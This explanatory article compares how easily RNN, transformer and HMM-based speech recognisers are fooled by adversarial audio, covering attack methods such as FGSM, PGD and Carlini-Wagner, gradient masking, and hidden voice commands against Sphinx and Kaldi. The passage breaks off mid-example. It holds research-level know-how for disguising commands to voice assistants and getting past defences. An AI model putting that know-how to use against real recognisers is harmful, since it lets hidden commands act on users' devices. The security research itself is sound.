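# Adversarial vulnerability of RNN, transformer and HMM-based speech recognisers compared

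## What kinds of speech recogniser are being compared?

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) systems, or speech recognisers, convert recorded speech into text. They are used in voice assistants, live captions and dictation software. Recognisers are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, in which an attacker adds a small computed change, called a perturbation, to a recording to make the recogniser transcribe words no listener hears. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants a particular transcript, and untargeted if any wrong transcript will do.

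Papers that test whether some speech recognisers are easier to fool than others usually sort them under three labels. An HMM-based recogniser uses a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of a process that moves through a series of unobserved states. A recurrent neural network (RNN) works through a sequence one step at a time. A transformer is a neural network that relates all the steps of a sequence to one another at once. A recogniser has two main parts, and the labels do not all refer to the same part, so they are not direct alternatives.

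### From waveform to text

A one-second recording of somebody saying "see", sampled 16,000 times a second, is a list of 16,000 numbers, each giving the air pressure at one instant. A perturbation is a second list of the same length that the attacker adds to the recording, sample by sample.

The recogniser first cuts the waveform into short overlapping frames. For example, the version of DeepSpeech 2, built at Baidu by Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Hidden Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2017) uses 20-millisecond frames that start every 10 milliseconds. One second of sound therefore gives 99 frames of 320 samples, and nearly every sample falls into two of them. A Fourier transform then turns each frame into 161 features, each recording the strength of the sound at one frequency.

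The encoder then turns the features into a sequence of internal vectors, each describing a stretch of sound in the context of the sound around it. This sequence is usually shorter than the input. In this DeepSpeech 2, two layers each halve the number of time steps, so 99 frames become about 25 vectors. For each vector, the network assigns a probability to each of 29 symbols: the 26 letters, a space, an apostrophe and a "blank" that stands for no letter.

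The last step, decoding, turns 25 sets of probabilities into the three letters of "see". Nothing in the recording marks where the "s" stops, and the second "e" has no sound of its own, so the alignment between sound and text is unknown. Decoding methods differ mainly in how they handle this problem, and *End-to-End Speech Recognition*, a survey by Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023), classifies recognisers on that basis.

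### Two choices behind three labels

The attack literature mostly uses "RNN" and "transformer" for kinds of encoder, while "HMM" names a decoding method, so a recogniser can combine either kind of encoder with an HMM. *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications*, a survey by Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2022), lists an LSTM-HMM system that got 7.2% of words wrong on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations. LSTM (long short-term memory) is the most common kind of recurrent network in speech recognition, so this system is both an RNN and an HMM recogniser.

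*Exploring Neural Transducers for End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Battenberg, Chen and colleagues, 2017) compares the accuracy of three decoding methods, then examines how changes to the encoder affect each. For attacks, *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) separates the effects of encoder and decoding method most cleanly. It tests one recurrent and one transformer encoder, each with two decoding methods, for a total of four recognisers.

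Other comparisons change both parts at once. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) compares DeepSpeech 2 with a transformer recogniser from the Espresso toolkit. DeepSpeech 2 has a recurrent encoder and assigns a symbol to every time step, while the Espresso model has a transformer encoder and a separate decoder that produces the text token by token. The Espresso model is also much larger, and it made fewer than half as many errors on unaltered speech (4.4% against 10.9%). If one of the two is easier to fool, the experiment doesn't show which of these differences is responsible.

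The names can be misleading. The "RNN transducer" is a decoding method that also works with encoders that contain no recurrent network. "Transformer" sometimes describes only the decoder, without specifying the type of encoder.

### How a change in one frame reaches the others

An attacker changes samples, and each sample touches only a frame or two directly. What happens after that depends on the encoder.

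In a recurrent layer the vector for frame t depends on that frame's input and on the vector before it:

hₜ = f(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b)

Here xₜ is the input at frame t, W and U are tables of weights set during training, b is a constant and f is a simple nonlinear function. A change in frame 10 alters h₁₀, which alters h₁₁, and so on. The change passes through U and f fifty times between frame 10 and frame 60, and it may fade or grow on the way. A one-directional layer passes changes only forward in time. A bidirectional layer, which DeepSpeech 2 uses, also runs a second chain from the end of the recording to the beginning, so every output depends on the whole input.

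Self-attention, the operation at the heart of a transformer, has no chain. The layer computes a weight for every pair of frames from how well their contents match, and the output at frame t is a weighted average over all frames:

zₜ = Σᵤ αₜᵤ vᵤ, where the weights αₜᵤ for each t add up to 1

A change in frame 10 can therefore affect the output for frame 60 within a single layer. It changes v₁₀, the vector that frame 10 contributes to the average. It also changes the weights, and because they must add up to 1, any extra weight on frame 10 reduces the total weight on the other frames.

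Many current encoders mix self-attention with convolution, which combines each frame with a fixed window of neighbours. The standard example is the Conformer (Gulati, Qin and colleagues at Google, 2020), which uses convolution for local detail and self-attention for relations across the whole recording. A change to the input can spread further in one step in a transformer, but this is only weak evidence that transformers are more fragile, because training also determines how much of the change is passed on.

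### The decoding methods

The oldest recognisers in the attack literature combine an HMM with Gaussian mixtures (GMM-HMM) and have no neural encoder. The HMM represents each phoneme, a unit of sound such as the "s" in "see", as a few states in a row. At every frame the process either stays in its current state or moves to the next, which allows for slow and fast speakers. A Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves fitted to training data, gives the probability that a given state would produce the features of a given frame. The recogniser then searches for the word sequence W that maximises P(X | W) × P(W), where X stands for the features. A pronunciation dictionary links words to phonemes, and a separately trained language model supplies P(W), the probability of the words without regard to the audio. For "see", the search only has to find a path through the states of "s" and then those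 of "ee", because the dictionary supplies the spelling.

A hybrid HMM recogniser (DNN-HMM) keeps the states, dictionary, language model and search, but replaces the Gaussian mixtures with a neural network. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) describes how this works in Kaldi, an open-source toolkit from Johns Hopkins University. The network scores every HMM state at every frame. Kaldi merges the grammar, dictionary and transition probabilities into one large graph, then searches it for the best path. Training the network requires the correct state for every frame. According to *End-to-end Continuous Speech Recognition using Attention-based Recurrent NN* (2014), developers get these states from an older GMM-HMM system by forced alignment, which matches a known transcript to the sound. In the table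 that Huynh and colleagues compiled, errors on Switchboard fall from 21.2% with Gaussian mixtures to 14.2% with a neural network.

Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) does away with the dictionary and the HMM. The network outputs one symbol or a blank at each time step, and a fixed rule turns the result into text: merge repeated symbols, then delete the blanks. Prabhavalkar and colleagues illustrate it with "see" over ten steps. Writing "–" for the blank, one valid alignment is

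s – – e e – e e – –

The rule merges each "e e" into a single "e", and the blank between the two pairs keeps the two letters apart. Many other alignments give the same word, and training adds up the probabilities of all of them:

P(text | sound) = Σ over valid alignments of P(a₁ | h₁) × P(a₂ | h₂) × … × P(a_T | h_T)

Here aₜ is the symbol at step t, hₜ is the encoder's vector at that step and T is the number of steps. The product shows CTC's main simplification, which is that, given the encoder's output, the choice of symbol at one step doesn't affect the choice at the next. In this respect CTC resembles the hybrid design, and *Adaptation Algorithms for Neural Network-Based Speech Recognition* (2020) likens it to a hybrid system's acoustic model, the part that scores sounds. CTC systems often use an external language model to correct spelling. Żelasko and colleagues, in their attacks on DeepSpeech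 2, and Olivier and Raj didn't use one, so the recognisers they tested had no separate check on whether the output was plausible English.

An attention encoder-decoder has a second network, the decoder, that writes the transcript one token at a time. A token may be a letter or a piece of a word. An early example is Listen, Attend and Spell (LAS), which Chan, Jaitly and colleagues (2015) built with recurrent networks for both parts. Before each letter, the decoder compares its state with every encoder vector, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the vectors. From that average and the letters already written, it computes probabilities for the next letter. It stops when it produces an end-of-sentence marker. LAS does not assume that letters are independent of each other, but an early mistake can cause later ones. To reduce this problem, Chan and colleagues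 sometimes fed the decoder its own guesses during training, which lowered the error rate on Google voice searches from 16.2% to 14.1%. Adding a language model lowered it to 10.3%, still above the 8.0% of the best hybrid HMM system at the time.

The transducer (RNN-T), which Graves (2012) introduced in *Sequence Transduction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, falls between CTC and attention. It keeps CTC's blank and adds a prediction network that takes the text written so far. At each encoder vector the system may output any number of symbols, and a blank means "go to the next vector". With seven vectors, "see" could come out as

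– s – – – e e – – –

which contains seven blanks, one for each step forward, and needs no special treatment for the double "e". Each symbol depends on the current stretch of sound and on the preceding text, but the decoder cannot look back over the whole recording as an attention decoder does. With a one-directional encoder a transducer can write while the speaker is still talking. The prediction network was recurrent in Graves's design. Later versions, Prabhavalkar and colleagues report, replaced it with a simple lookup table over the last few tokens at no great cost, which leaves "RNN transducers" that may contain no recurrent network anywhere.

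### Which designs are in use now

Many of the attack experiments date from 2018 to 2022, and the field has changed since. The best public count of recognisers by type is in *Open ASR Leaderboard* by Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025), a benchmark that covered 86 systems on 27 March 2026, 74 of them with open weights. They sorted the open models by encoder and by decoder, counting mixed models twice, which gave 78 entries. Of these, 28 have Conformer-type encoders and 25 have encoders taken from Whisper, OpenAI's recogniser. Another 15 use self-supervised pretraining, in which developers first train the encoder on speech without transcripts, and 10 have custom encoders. For decoding, 32 entries use transformer decoders, 26 use CTC, 8 use transducers and 12 use large language models, which write token by token like other attention decoders but have already been trained on text.

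The count has no row for recurrent encoders and no column for HMM search. This is good evidence that neither leads among open models, but weaker evidence that nobody uses them, because the benchmark draws on four common toolkits that don't include Kaldi and lists no architecture for the closed commercial systems. Schönherr and colleagues took apart the firmware of an Amazon Echo in 2018 and found signs that it ran Kaldi. Researchers also still study HMM systems. *A Comparative Analysis on ASR System Combination for Attention, CTC, Factored Hybrid* (2025) includes a modern hybrid HMM model alongside attention, CTC and transducer models.

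The newer decoding methods coexist because some are more accurate and others are faster. Cohere Labs' model, the most accurate open model on the leaderboard's English test, combines a Conformer-type encoder with a transformer decoder. It gets 5.42% of words wrong and transcribes at 525 times the speed of the recording. NVIDIA's best transducer gets 6.05% wrong but runs at 3,390 times the speed of the recording. Whisper Large v3 is less accurate and slower than both, getting 7.44% wrong at 146 times, but it covers 99 languages.

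The table classifies the systems that recur in the attack literature. Of these, DeepSpeech 2 and Whisper are complete recognisers, Kaldi is a toolkit, and the Conformer is an encoder that works with almost any decoding method.

| System | Encoder | Decoding method | Standing in 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphinx (Carnegie Mellon University) | none; Gaussian mixtures score the frames | HMM search | historical |
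| Kaldi | neural network of various kinds | hybrid HMM search | outside the leaderboard's toolkits; hybrid HMMs continue in research |
| DeepSpeech 2 | convolutional, then recurrent | CTC | long overtaken in accuracy; familiar as a test target |
| LAS | recurrent | attention | original model historical; the design continues in Whisper |
| Espresso transformer | transformer | attention | research model of about 2020 |
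| Conformer | self-attention with convolution | CTC, transducer, attention or language model | most common encoder type among open models |
| wav2vec 2.0 | transformer with self-supervised pretraining | usually CTC | in use, for instance in Meta's recogniser for over 1,600 languages |
| Whisper | transformer | attention | in wide use, also as a source of encoders for other models |

Researchers who attack current systems divide them in much the same way. *GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026) names CTC, attention encoder-decoders and recognisers built on large language models as the three families that dominate deployment. The list omits transducers, although streaming products rely on them and the leaderboard includes eight of them.

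### Measuring errors and noise

Two numbers appear in almost every attack experiment. The first, the word error rate (WER), compares a transcript with a reference:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substituted words, D the number of deleted words, I the number of inserted words and N the number of words in the reference. The rate can exceed 100% because insertions add errors without increasing N. If a speaker says "call me" and the recogniser writes "open the front door", two substitutions and two insertions make four errors for two reference words, or 200%. An empty transcript scores better, at 100%, because its only errors are the two deletions.

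Żelasko and colleagues measured WERs of 139.3% for the Espresso transformer under one strong attack and 485.7% under another, for a version trained without a common regularisation technique. Substitutions and deletions together cannot exceed 100%, so in the second case the model must have inserted at least 3.8 words for every word spoken. An attention decoder can insert this many because the length of its output is not tied to the number of frames, whereas CTC cannot output more symbols than it has time steps. WER also does not measure changes in meaning. Transcribing "turn the light off" as "turn the light on" reverses the command but is only one error in four words, or 25%.

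For targeted attacks, researchers also compute the target WER, which uses the attacker's chosen sentence as the reference. If the attacker wanted "open the front door", the transcript above has a target WER of 0% and the attack has succeeded completely. If the recogniser had written "open a front door", the target WER would be 25%. A successful targeted attack therefore has a low target WER, while a successful untargeted attack has a high WER against the true transcript.

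The second number is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which gives the loudness of the speech relative to the perturbation, in decibels:

SNR = 20 log₁₀ (‖x‖ / ‖δ‖)

Here x is the recording, δ the perturbation, and ‖·‖ the square root of the sum of the squared samples. A higher SNR means a quieter attack. At 0 dB the perturbation is as strong as the speech, at 20 dB it has 10% of the speech's amplitude, and at 40 dB it has 1%. Olivier and Raj estimate that noise stops disturbing comprehension at roughly 20 dB and becomes imperceptible at 30 to 40 dB, but they warn that both thresholds are approximate. This is partly because SNR averages over the whole recording. A click in a pause can have the same SNR as a faint hiss under loud speech, but a listener will notice the click.

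Some experiments instead limit the largest change to any single sample, and converting that limit to decibels requires knowing how loud the recording is. For speech with a typical (root-mean-square) amplitude of 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1, changing every sample by 0.001 gives an SNR of 34 dB, within the range that Olivier and Raj call imperceptible. Changing every sample by 0.2, the largest limit that Żelasko and colleagues tried, gives an SNR of −12 dB, which means the noise has four times the amplitude of the voice. Their 485.7% figure comes from that setting, where a human listener would also have trouble.

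## How did attacks on image classifiers begin, and what changes for speech?

Most attacks on speech recognisers adapt methods that researchers developed for image classifiers between 2013 and 2017. An image classifier takes a grid of pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list, so an attack on it is easier to formulate than an attack on a speech recogniser.

### The first adversarial images

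Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial example". A change too faint to see does not alter what a picture shows, so a good network should keep its label. To test this, they searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choosing:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ such that C(x + δ) = y* and every pixel of x + δ stays between 0 and 1

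Here x is the image, δ is the perturbation, C(x) is the label the network gives to x, and y* is the label the attacker wants. The L2 norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The attack looks for the perturbation with the smallest L2 norm that makes the network label the image y*.

A label switches abruptly from one value to another, so it gives a search no hint about which way to move. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition on the label with a loss L(x, y*), a number that falls smoothly as the network gives y* more probability:

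minimise c‖δ‖ + L(x + δ, y*)

The constant c sets how heavily the search penalises larger perturbations, and they repeated the search with different values of c to find a small perturbation that worked. The search follows the gradient of the loss, which gives the amount the loss would change for a slight increase in each pixel's value. Developers use gradients to adjust a network's weights during training, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image.

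The search succeeded for every image tested, on every network. Hard-to-see changes to one set of photographs led AlexNet, a well-known image network of the time, to label every picture an ostrich. Random noise did far less damage. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits barely readable, yet a network still got 51% of them right. Computed perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%.

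Some perturbations also worked on networks other than the one under attack. Perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.065, computed on a network with two layers of 200 units, fooled a network with layers of 100 units 20.3% of the time. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 never fooled that second network, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 fooled it 5% of the time. This transferability makes it unlikely that adversarial examples are accidents of a single training run.

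### The linear argument, worked on audio

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as rare pockets that random sampling would seldom find. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler cause. A linear model computes its score as a weighted sum of its inputs, w·x, so a perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. If an attacker may change each input by at most ε, the score rises most when inputs with positive weights increase by ε and inputs with negative weights decrease by ε. With n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, the score rises by ε × m × n.

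Audio has a very large n. Take a linear model that reads one second of sound at 16,000 samples a second, with an average absolute weight of 0.01, and let the attacker change each sample by 0.001. The score moves by

16,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.16

For ten seconds of audio, the score moves by 1.6, although no sample changes by more than before. If the signs were random, most of the changes would cancel. With weights of equal size, the score would typically move by about 0.0013 for one second and 0.004 for ten. The computed perturbation therefore moves the score about 126 times as far as random noise of the same strength for one second, and 400 times as far for ten.

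Real recognisers score symbols or words at many points instead of adding ten seconds of sound into one score, so extra length helps the attacker only to the extent that distant samples influence each score. The 320 samples in one 20-millisecond frame would contribute only 0.0032 in this example. The calculation also assumes that the average weight stays the same as the input grows.

Goodfellow and colleagues turned the argument into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

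δ = ε × sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, y is the correct label, and "sign" keeps only the direction of each element. The attack fixes the largest change to any one element (the L∞ norm) and takes a single step to increase the loss on the correct label. A targeted version replaces y with the attacker's chosen label, y*, and subtracts the step to reduce the loss on that label.

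With ε at 0.25 of the pixel range, FGSM made a network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits that people could still read. Training the same kind of network on FGSM examples lowered the error rate to 17.9%. Training it on random changes of the same size lowered the rate only to 86.2%, as expected from the cancellation argument. Goodfellow and colleagues expected recurrent networks to share the weakness because they considered LSTMs to be among the designs that are nearly linear to make training easier.

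### Where the linear argument stops

For a linear model, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation within the limit. For a deep network, the gradient describes the model only near the input, and the evidence on how far that description holds is mixed. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the target label's score changed almost linearly along a straight line from an image to its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9.

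*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reaches the opposite conclusion. Many networks consist of many linear pieces joined together, and the paper finds that an image and its FGSM version lie on different pieces. The path between them also bends more than a path in a random direction. This rules out the strict version of the argument, in which a single linear piece covers both images. It doesn't contradict Carlini and Wagner's measurement, because a path made of many short pieces can still be nearly straight overall.

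The near-linearity argument weakens further for larger perturbations. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that as successful perturbations grew, they matched the initial gradient less and less, and some pointed against it. For speech, Carlini and Wagner report in *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) that a single gradient step could make a recurrent recogniser get a phrase wrong but was not effective at producing a chosen phrase. They attribute this to non-linear feature extraction and to the many LSTM steps between sound and text. Near-linearity may help explain why a transcript is easy to corrupt, but producing a chosen one takes an attack that recomputes the gradient at each step.

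### Attacks that take many steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step on a smaller scale:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α × sign(∇ₓ L(xₖ, y)))

Here xₖ is the input after k steps and α is the step size. If an element has moved more than ε from its original value, the projection Π moves it back to the limit. If the limit is 0.001 and the step is 0.0002, an audio sample can reach the limit in five steps. A sixth step in the same direction has no effect, but if the gradient has changed sign, the sample moves back towards its original value. PGD searches for the largest loss within a fixed maximum perturbation. The targeted version minimises the loss on the attacker's chosen answer.

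A search of this kind might stop at a poor solution. Mądry and colleagues checked by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients would do much better. They then trained networks against PGD itself:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

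The inner part is the attack, and the outer part is training, which chooses the weights θ that keep the loss low under attack. In 2017 the resulting networks correctly classified more than 89% of handwritten digits and 46% of small colour photographs under the strongest attacks tried. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tried to break the method on the photographs and measured 47% accuracy, so the claim held.

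The Carlini-Wagner attack returns to the aim of Szegedy and colleagues, which was the smallest perturbation that gives a chosen result:

minimise ‖δ‖ + c × g(x + δ), with every pixel of x + δ in the valid range

g(x) = max( [highest score of any other label] − [score of y*], −κ )

The scores are the network's raw outputs before it converts them to probabilities. With κ = 0, g is positive while another label scores higher than y* and zero once y* has the top score. After that, the search can improve only by shrinking the perturbation. A larger κ makes the search continue until y* outscores every other label by a margin. Carlini and Wagner recommend this for perturbations meant to transfer to another network.

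The size of the perturbation depends heavily on the choice of g. Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions, and the best gave perturbations about a third the size of those from the worst, which was the loss that earlier attacks had mostly used. The constant c balances the two terms. In their tests on digits, attacks rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. When c was above 1, attacks always succeeded but the perturbations were larger than necessary, so they searched for the smallest c that worked.

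"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) introduced attacks that defeated defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first. Distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attacks succeeded on 100% of images. Adversarial examples still existed for the distilled networks, and the earlier attacks had failed to find them.

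Researchers measure a speech recogniser's robustness differently under PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack. PGD limits how loud the noise can be, so they compare recognisers by word error rate. The Carlini-Wagner attack is meant to produce a chosen transcript, so they compare how often it succeeds and how loud the perturbation has to be. A recogniser can do well under one attack and badly under the other.

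### What the attacker wants and knows

In the notation above, a targeted attack must achieve C(x + δ) = y*, while an untargeted attack needs only C(x + δ) ≠ y. For images, Carlini and Wagner treat the untargeted attack as a shortcut for trying every wrong label and keeping the one that needs the smallest change. With ten labels, the full method takes nine searches. A speech recogniser has no short list of possible outputs, and some are much easier to reach than others. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on voice systems, suggests that turning "lock" into "clock" may be easier than turning it into "open".

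Success rates for targeted attacks on speech depend on how researchers choose the targets. Olivier and Raj kept three target sentences and used the one closest in length to the true transcript, while Żelasko and colleagues chose random phrases of similar length for FGSM and PGD.

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker lacks the weights but can submit recordings and see the results. This attacker can estimate the gradient with enough queries, or attack a substitute model and hope the perturbation transfers. Abdullah and colleagues add two categories because a recogniser has several parts. A grey-box attacker knows some of them, such as the feature extraction. A no-box attacker cannot even submit queries, like a caller who wants to mislead a telephone surveillance system. The attack also depends on whether the recogniser returns probabilities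 or only a transcript, and on how many queries the attacker can make.

White-box attacks suit comparisons between architectures because they cannot fail for lack of information about the model, though they may still fail because the gradient is useless.

### Gradient masking

If a recogniser first rounds every audio sample to a coarse scale, a tiny change to a sample usually disappears in the rounding. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and PGD makes no progress. This effect, called gradient masking, makes the recogniser look robust even if every recording has adversarial examples close to it. Athalye and colleagues get past such defences by applying the rounding when they run the model but ignoring it when they compute the gradient. The resulting gradient is approximate, but over many steps it is good enough to find adversarial examples.

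Athalye and colleagues also trace masking to randomness in the model and to very deep computations, in which gradients shrink towards zero or grow out of control. Recurrent recognisers are exposed to shrinking and growing gradients because a gradient has to pass back through every time step. Seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 relied on masking or similar effects. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

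They list five warning signs:

- A one-step attack beats an iterated attack under the same limit. The iterated attack should be stronger, so it has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker knows more.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some inputs. With no limit, the attacker could replace the input altogether.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
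- Raising the limit does not raise the success rate.

Gradient masking can arise unintentionally. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) describes an image network trained on one-step attacks. The network became robust to such attacks mainly because its gradients became less informative. A random step followed by one gradient step did more damage than two gradient steps, so the gradient near the original image was a worse guide than a random direction.

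The first warning sign also appears in speech. With perturbations limited to 0.01 per sample, Żelasko and colleagues measured a word error rate of 65.3% for the Espresso transformer under FGSM but only 22.6% under PGD. They then retrained it without label smoothing, which trains a model to give slightly less than full probability to the correct symbol. This reversed the order, with error rates of 22.2% under FGSM and 58.6% under PGD. DeepSpeech 2 showed the expected order, with 77.9% under FGSM and 97.5% under PGD.

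Masking due to label smoothing is a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't prove it. PGD ran for only seven steps. Both attacks also aimed at a target phrase, while the word error rates measure damage to the true transcript. A single large step in the wrong direction could do more of that damage than several smaller steps towards the target. The 22.6% is therefore weak evidence that the transformer is robust.

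Finding none of the five signs would not have ruled out masking either. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, criticise researchers for treating the signs as a conclusive test, because some cases of masking don't show them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls its own, longer checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient". The safest check is to try several attacks that search in different ways.

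### What changes for speech

A speech recogniser outputs a sequence of unknown length instead of a single label, so the attacker replaces the loss on a label with a loss on a whole transcript. An attack can also partly succeed, so researchers report the word error rate against the target transcript (target WER) alongside the share of attacks that produce that transcript exactly.

The target phrase must also be short enough for the recording. "Open the front door" has 19 characters including spaces, and CTC requires a blank between the two o's in "door", which makes 20 symbols. DeepSpeech 2 outputs about 25 symbols a second, so the sentence needs at least 0.8 seconds of audio, and no perturbation can make the model transcribe it from a half-second recording.

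If the recording is long enough, the decoding method determines how much of the timing the attacker must choose. The CTC loss adds up all valid alignments, so the attacker doesn't have to choose where each letter falls. An attacker who uses the frame-by-frame training loss of a hybrid HMM recogniser, however, has to work out an alignment for a sentence nobody spoke.

Image classifiers almost always read raw pixels, as Abdullah and colleagues point out, while many speech recognisers read features that a fixed signal-processing procedure extracts from the audio samples an attacker can change. A common choice is mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which compress the spectrum of each frame in a way that roughly imitates hearing. Changing the features directly would be easier, but the frames overlap, and there may be no waveform that produces the altered features. The attacker therefore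 has to compute the gradient through the extraction step, back to the samples. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) describes how Carlini and Wagner rewrote the MFCC calculation to allow this and then optimised the whole waveform at once. Żelasko and colleagues made a similar change to Espresso.

Attackers can also exploit differences between what feature extraction preserves and what people hear, without needing a gradient. The Kenansville attack, which Olivier and Raj tested, removes the weakest frequency components of a recording. This leaves speech largely intact for a listener but can cause recognition errors.

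The search at the end of decoding has no useful gradient either. Beam search, a common method, keeps a few promising transcripts at each step and drops the rest, and a tiny change in the sound usually changes none of those choices. An attacker can instead compute the gradient from the network's probabilities before the search, then run the full recogniser to check the transcript. According to Abdullah and colleagues, the final text may then differ from the target. As in the rounding example, this obstacle makes the attack harder but does not show that adversarial examples are absent.

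The norms that researchers use for images are a poor guide to what people hear. Goodfellow and colleagues justified a limit on each pixel by noting that 8-bit images discard any detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a smaller change should not matter. By the same reasoning, a change to 16-bit audio on a scale from −1 to 1 would have to be smaller than about 0.00003, the size of one step. A change of 0.001 covers about 33 steps.

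A fixed limit also doesn't account for how loud the speech is. The change of 0.001 that lies 34 dB below a voice of ordinary strength lies only 14 dB below a voice one-tenth as strong. Perceived loudness also doesn't rise in proportion to physical intensity. According to Abdullah and colleagues, a sound must be eight times as intense to seem twice as loud. Hearing is more sensitive at some frequencies than others, and one sound can mask another, which some attackers exploit to keep perturbations below the threshold of hearing. Two perturbations with the same norm can therefore differ greatly in how noticeable they are, so comparing recognisers at the same norm does not necessarily compare them at the same level of audibility.

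## How are HMM-based recognisers attacked?

The earliest attacks on speech recognisers, in 2015 and 2016, turned commands into sounds that people heard as noise. From 2018, researchers attacked hybrid HMM recognisers with gradient methods developed for images, which let them hide a command in an ordinary recording.

### Commands disguised as noise

The attack in *Cocaine Noodles* (Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) exploits the fact that feature extraction discards information. *Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) describes how it works. A program computes the MFCCs of a spoken command, then builds a new waveform from them, a step called inverse feature extraction. MFCCs keep the rough shape of each frame's spectrum but lose details such as pitch, so many different waveforms have almost the same MFCCs. The program fills in the lost details with noise. The recogniser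 therefore receives nearly the same features as before, while a listener loses many of the cues that make speech intelligible.

The attacker needs no access to the model. They control how much detail survives by adjusting the length of the frames, the spacing between them, the number of frequency bands and the number of coefficients. They keep more detail if the recogniser misses the command and less if a person can still understand it.

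Carlini and colleagues repeated the attack on two smartphones running Google's recogniser, with a loudspeaker three metres away and background noise in the room. The phones recognised 60% of the disguised commands and 85% of the normal ones. People recruited online understood 41% of the disguised commands and 81% of the normal ones. Results varied widely between commands. The phones recognised the disguised "OK Google" 95% of the time, and fewer than a quarter of listeners understood it. They recognised the disguised "call 911" only 40% of the time, while 94% of listeners understood it. The researchers had thought that clip was unintelligible, but they already knew the words, which makes this hard to judge.

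They didn't know how Google's recogniser worked, so these results are not evidence about HMMs in particular. Their white-box attack does provide such evidence, because it targeted Sphinx, a GMM-HMM recogniser. They first used gradient descent to match the MFCCs of a spoken command, but this worked no better than the black-box method. They then stopped imitating a spoken command and instead allowed any sound that leads Sphinx through the HMM states of the target phrase in order.

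Sphinx describes each frame by 39 numbers: 13 MFCCs and two sets of 13 that record how the MFCCs change over time. Each HMM state has a mixture of eight Gaussians over these numbers. For a single Gaussian, the log-likelihood of a feature vector y is

log p(y) = constant − Σⱼ (yⱼ − μⱼ)² / (2σⱼ²)

Here μⱼ is the mean of feature j and σⱼ its standard deviation. To make the state as likely as possible, the attacker brings the features as close as possible to their means, which is a least-squares problem with an exact solution. The attacker then uses gradient descent to search for audio samples that produce those features. Each frame has 410 samples and shares 250 of them with the previous frame, so the attacker can choose only 160 new ones.

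Carlini and colleagues built the command one frame at a time because Sphinx keeps only the 100 best partial paths as it searches. It can therefore drop a command whose opening fits poorly, even if the rest fits perfectly.

Carlini and colleagues also took advantage of how HMMs handle timing. A phoneme in normal speech lasts about a dozen frames, but an HMM with three states per phoneme can pass through it in three. They aimed for four frames and used more only where Sphinx failed. The HMM is fairly insensitive to how often a state repeats, but people struggle to understand speech this compressed. "Okay google, take a picture" took 101 frames, or about one second at 16,000 samples a second.

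Sphinx recognised this command in 82 of 100 plays from a loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone. The clip took 32 hours to compute because the search played candidates through the loudspeaker and recorded them. Human listeners got the meaning right in only one of 377 transcriptions of the disguised commands, compared with 230 of 310 for normal speech. When the researchers placed a disguised phrase between two spoken ones, only 24% of listeners tried to transcribe it.

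People may not recognise such a sound as speech, but they hear a burst of noise and may become suspicious. The least-squares step also depends on the Gaussian formula, which a hybrid recogniser replaces with a neural network.

### A target for every frame

Schönherr and colleagues attacked a hybrid recogniser in Kaldi and started from an ordinary recording. To use the network's scores, the attacker has to decide which HMM state should win at each frame. Many sequences of states give the same words. Suppose the target is "see", the recording has 12 frames, and each of the two phonemes has three states. Dividing the frames equally gives

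s₁ s₁ s₂ s₂ s₃ s₃ e₁ e₁ e₂ e₂ e₃ e₃

If the recording happens to contain a hiss in its first eight frames, a better target is

s₁ s₁ s₁ s₂ s₂ s₂ s₃ s₃ e₁ e₂ e₃ e₃

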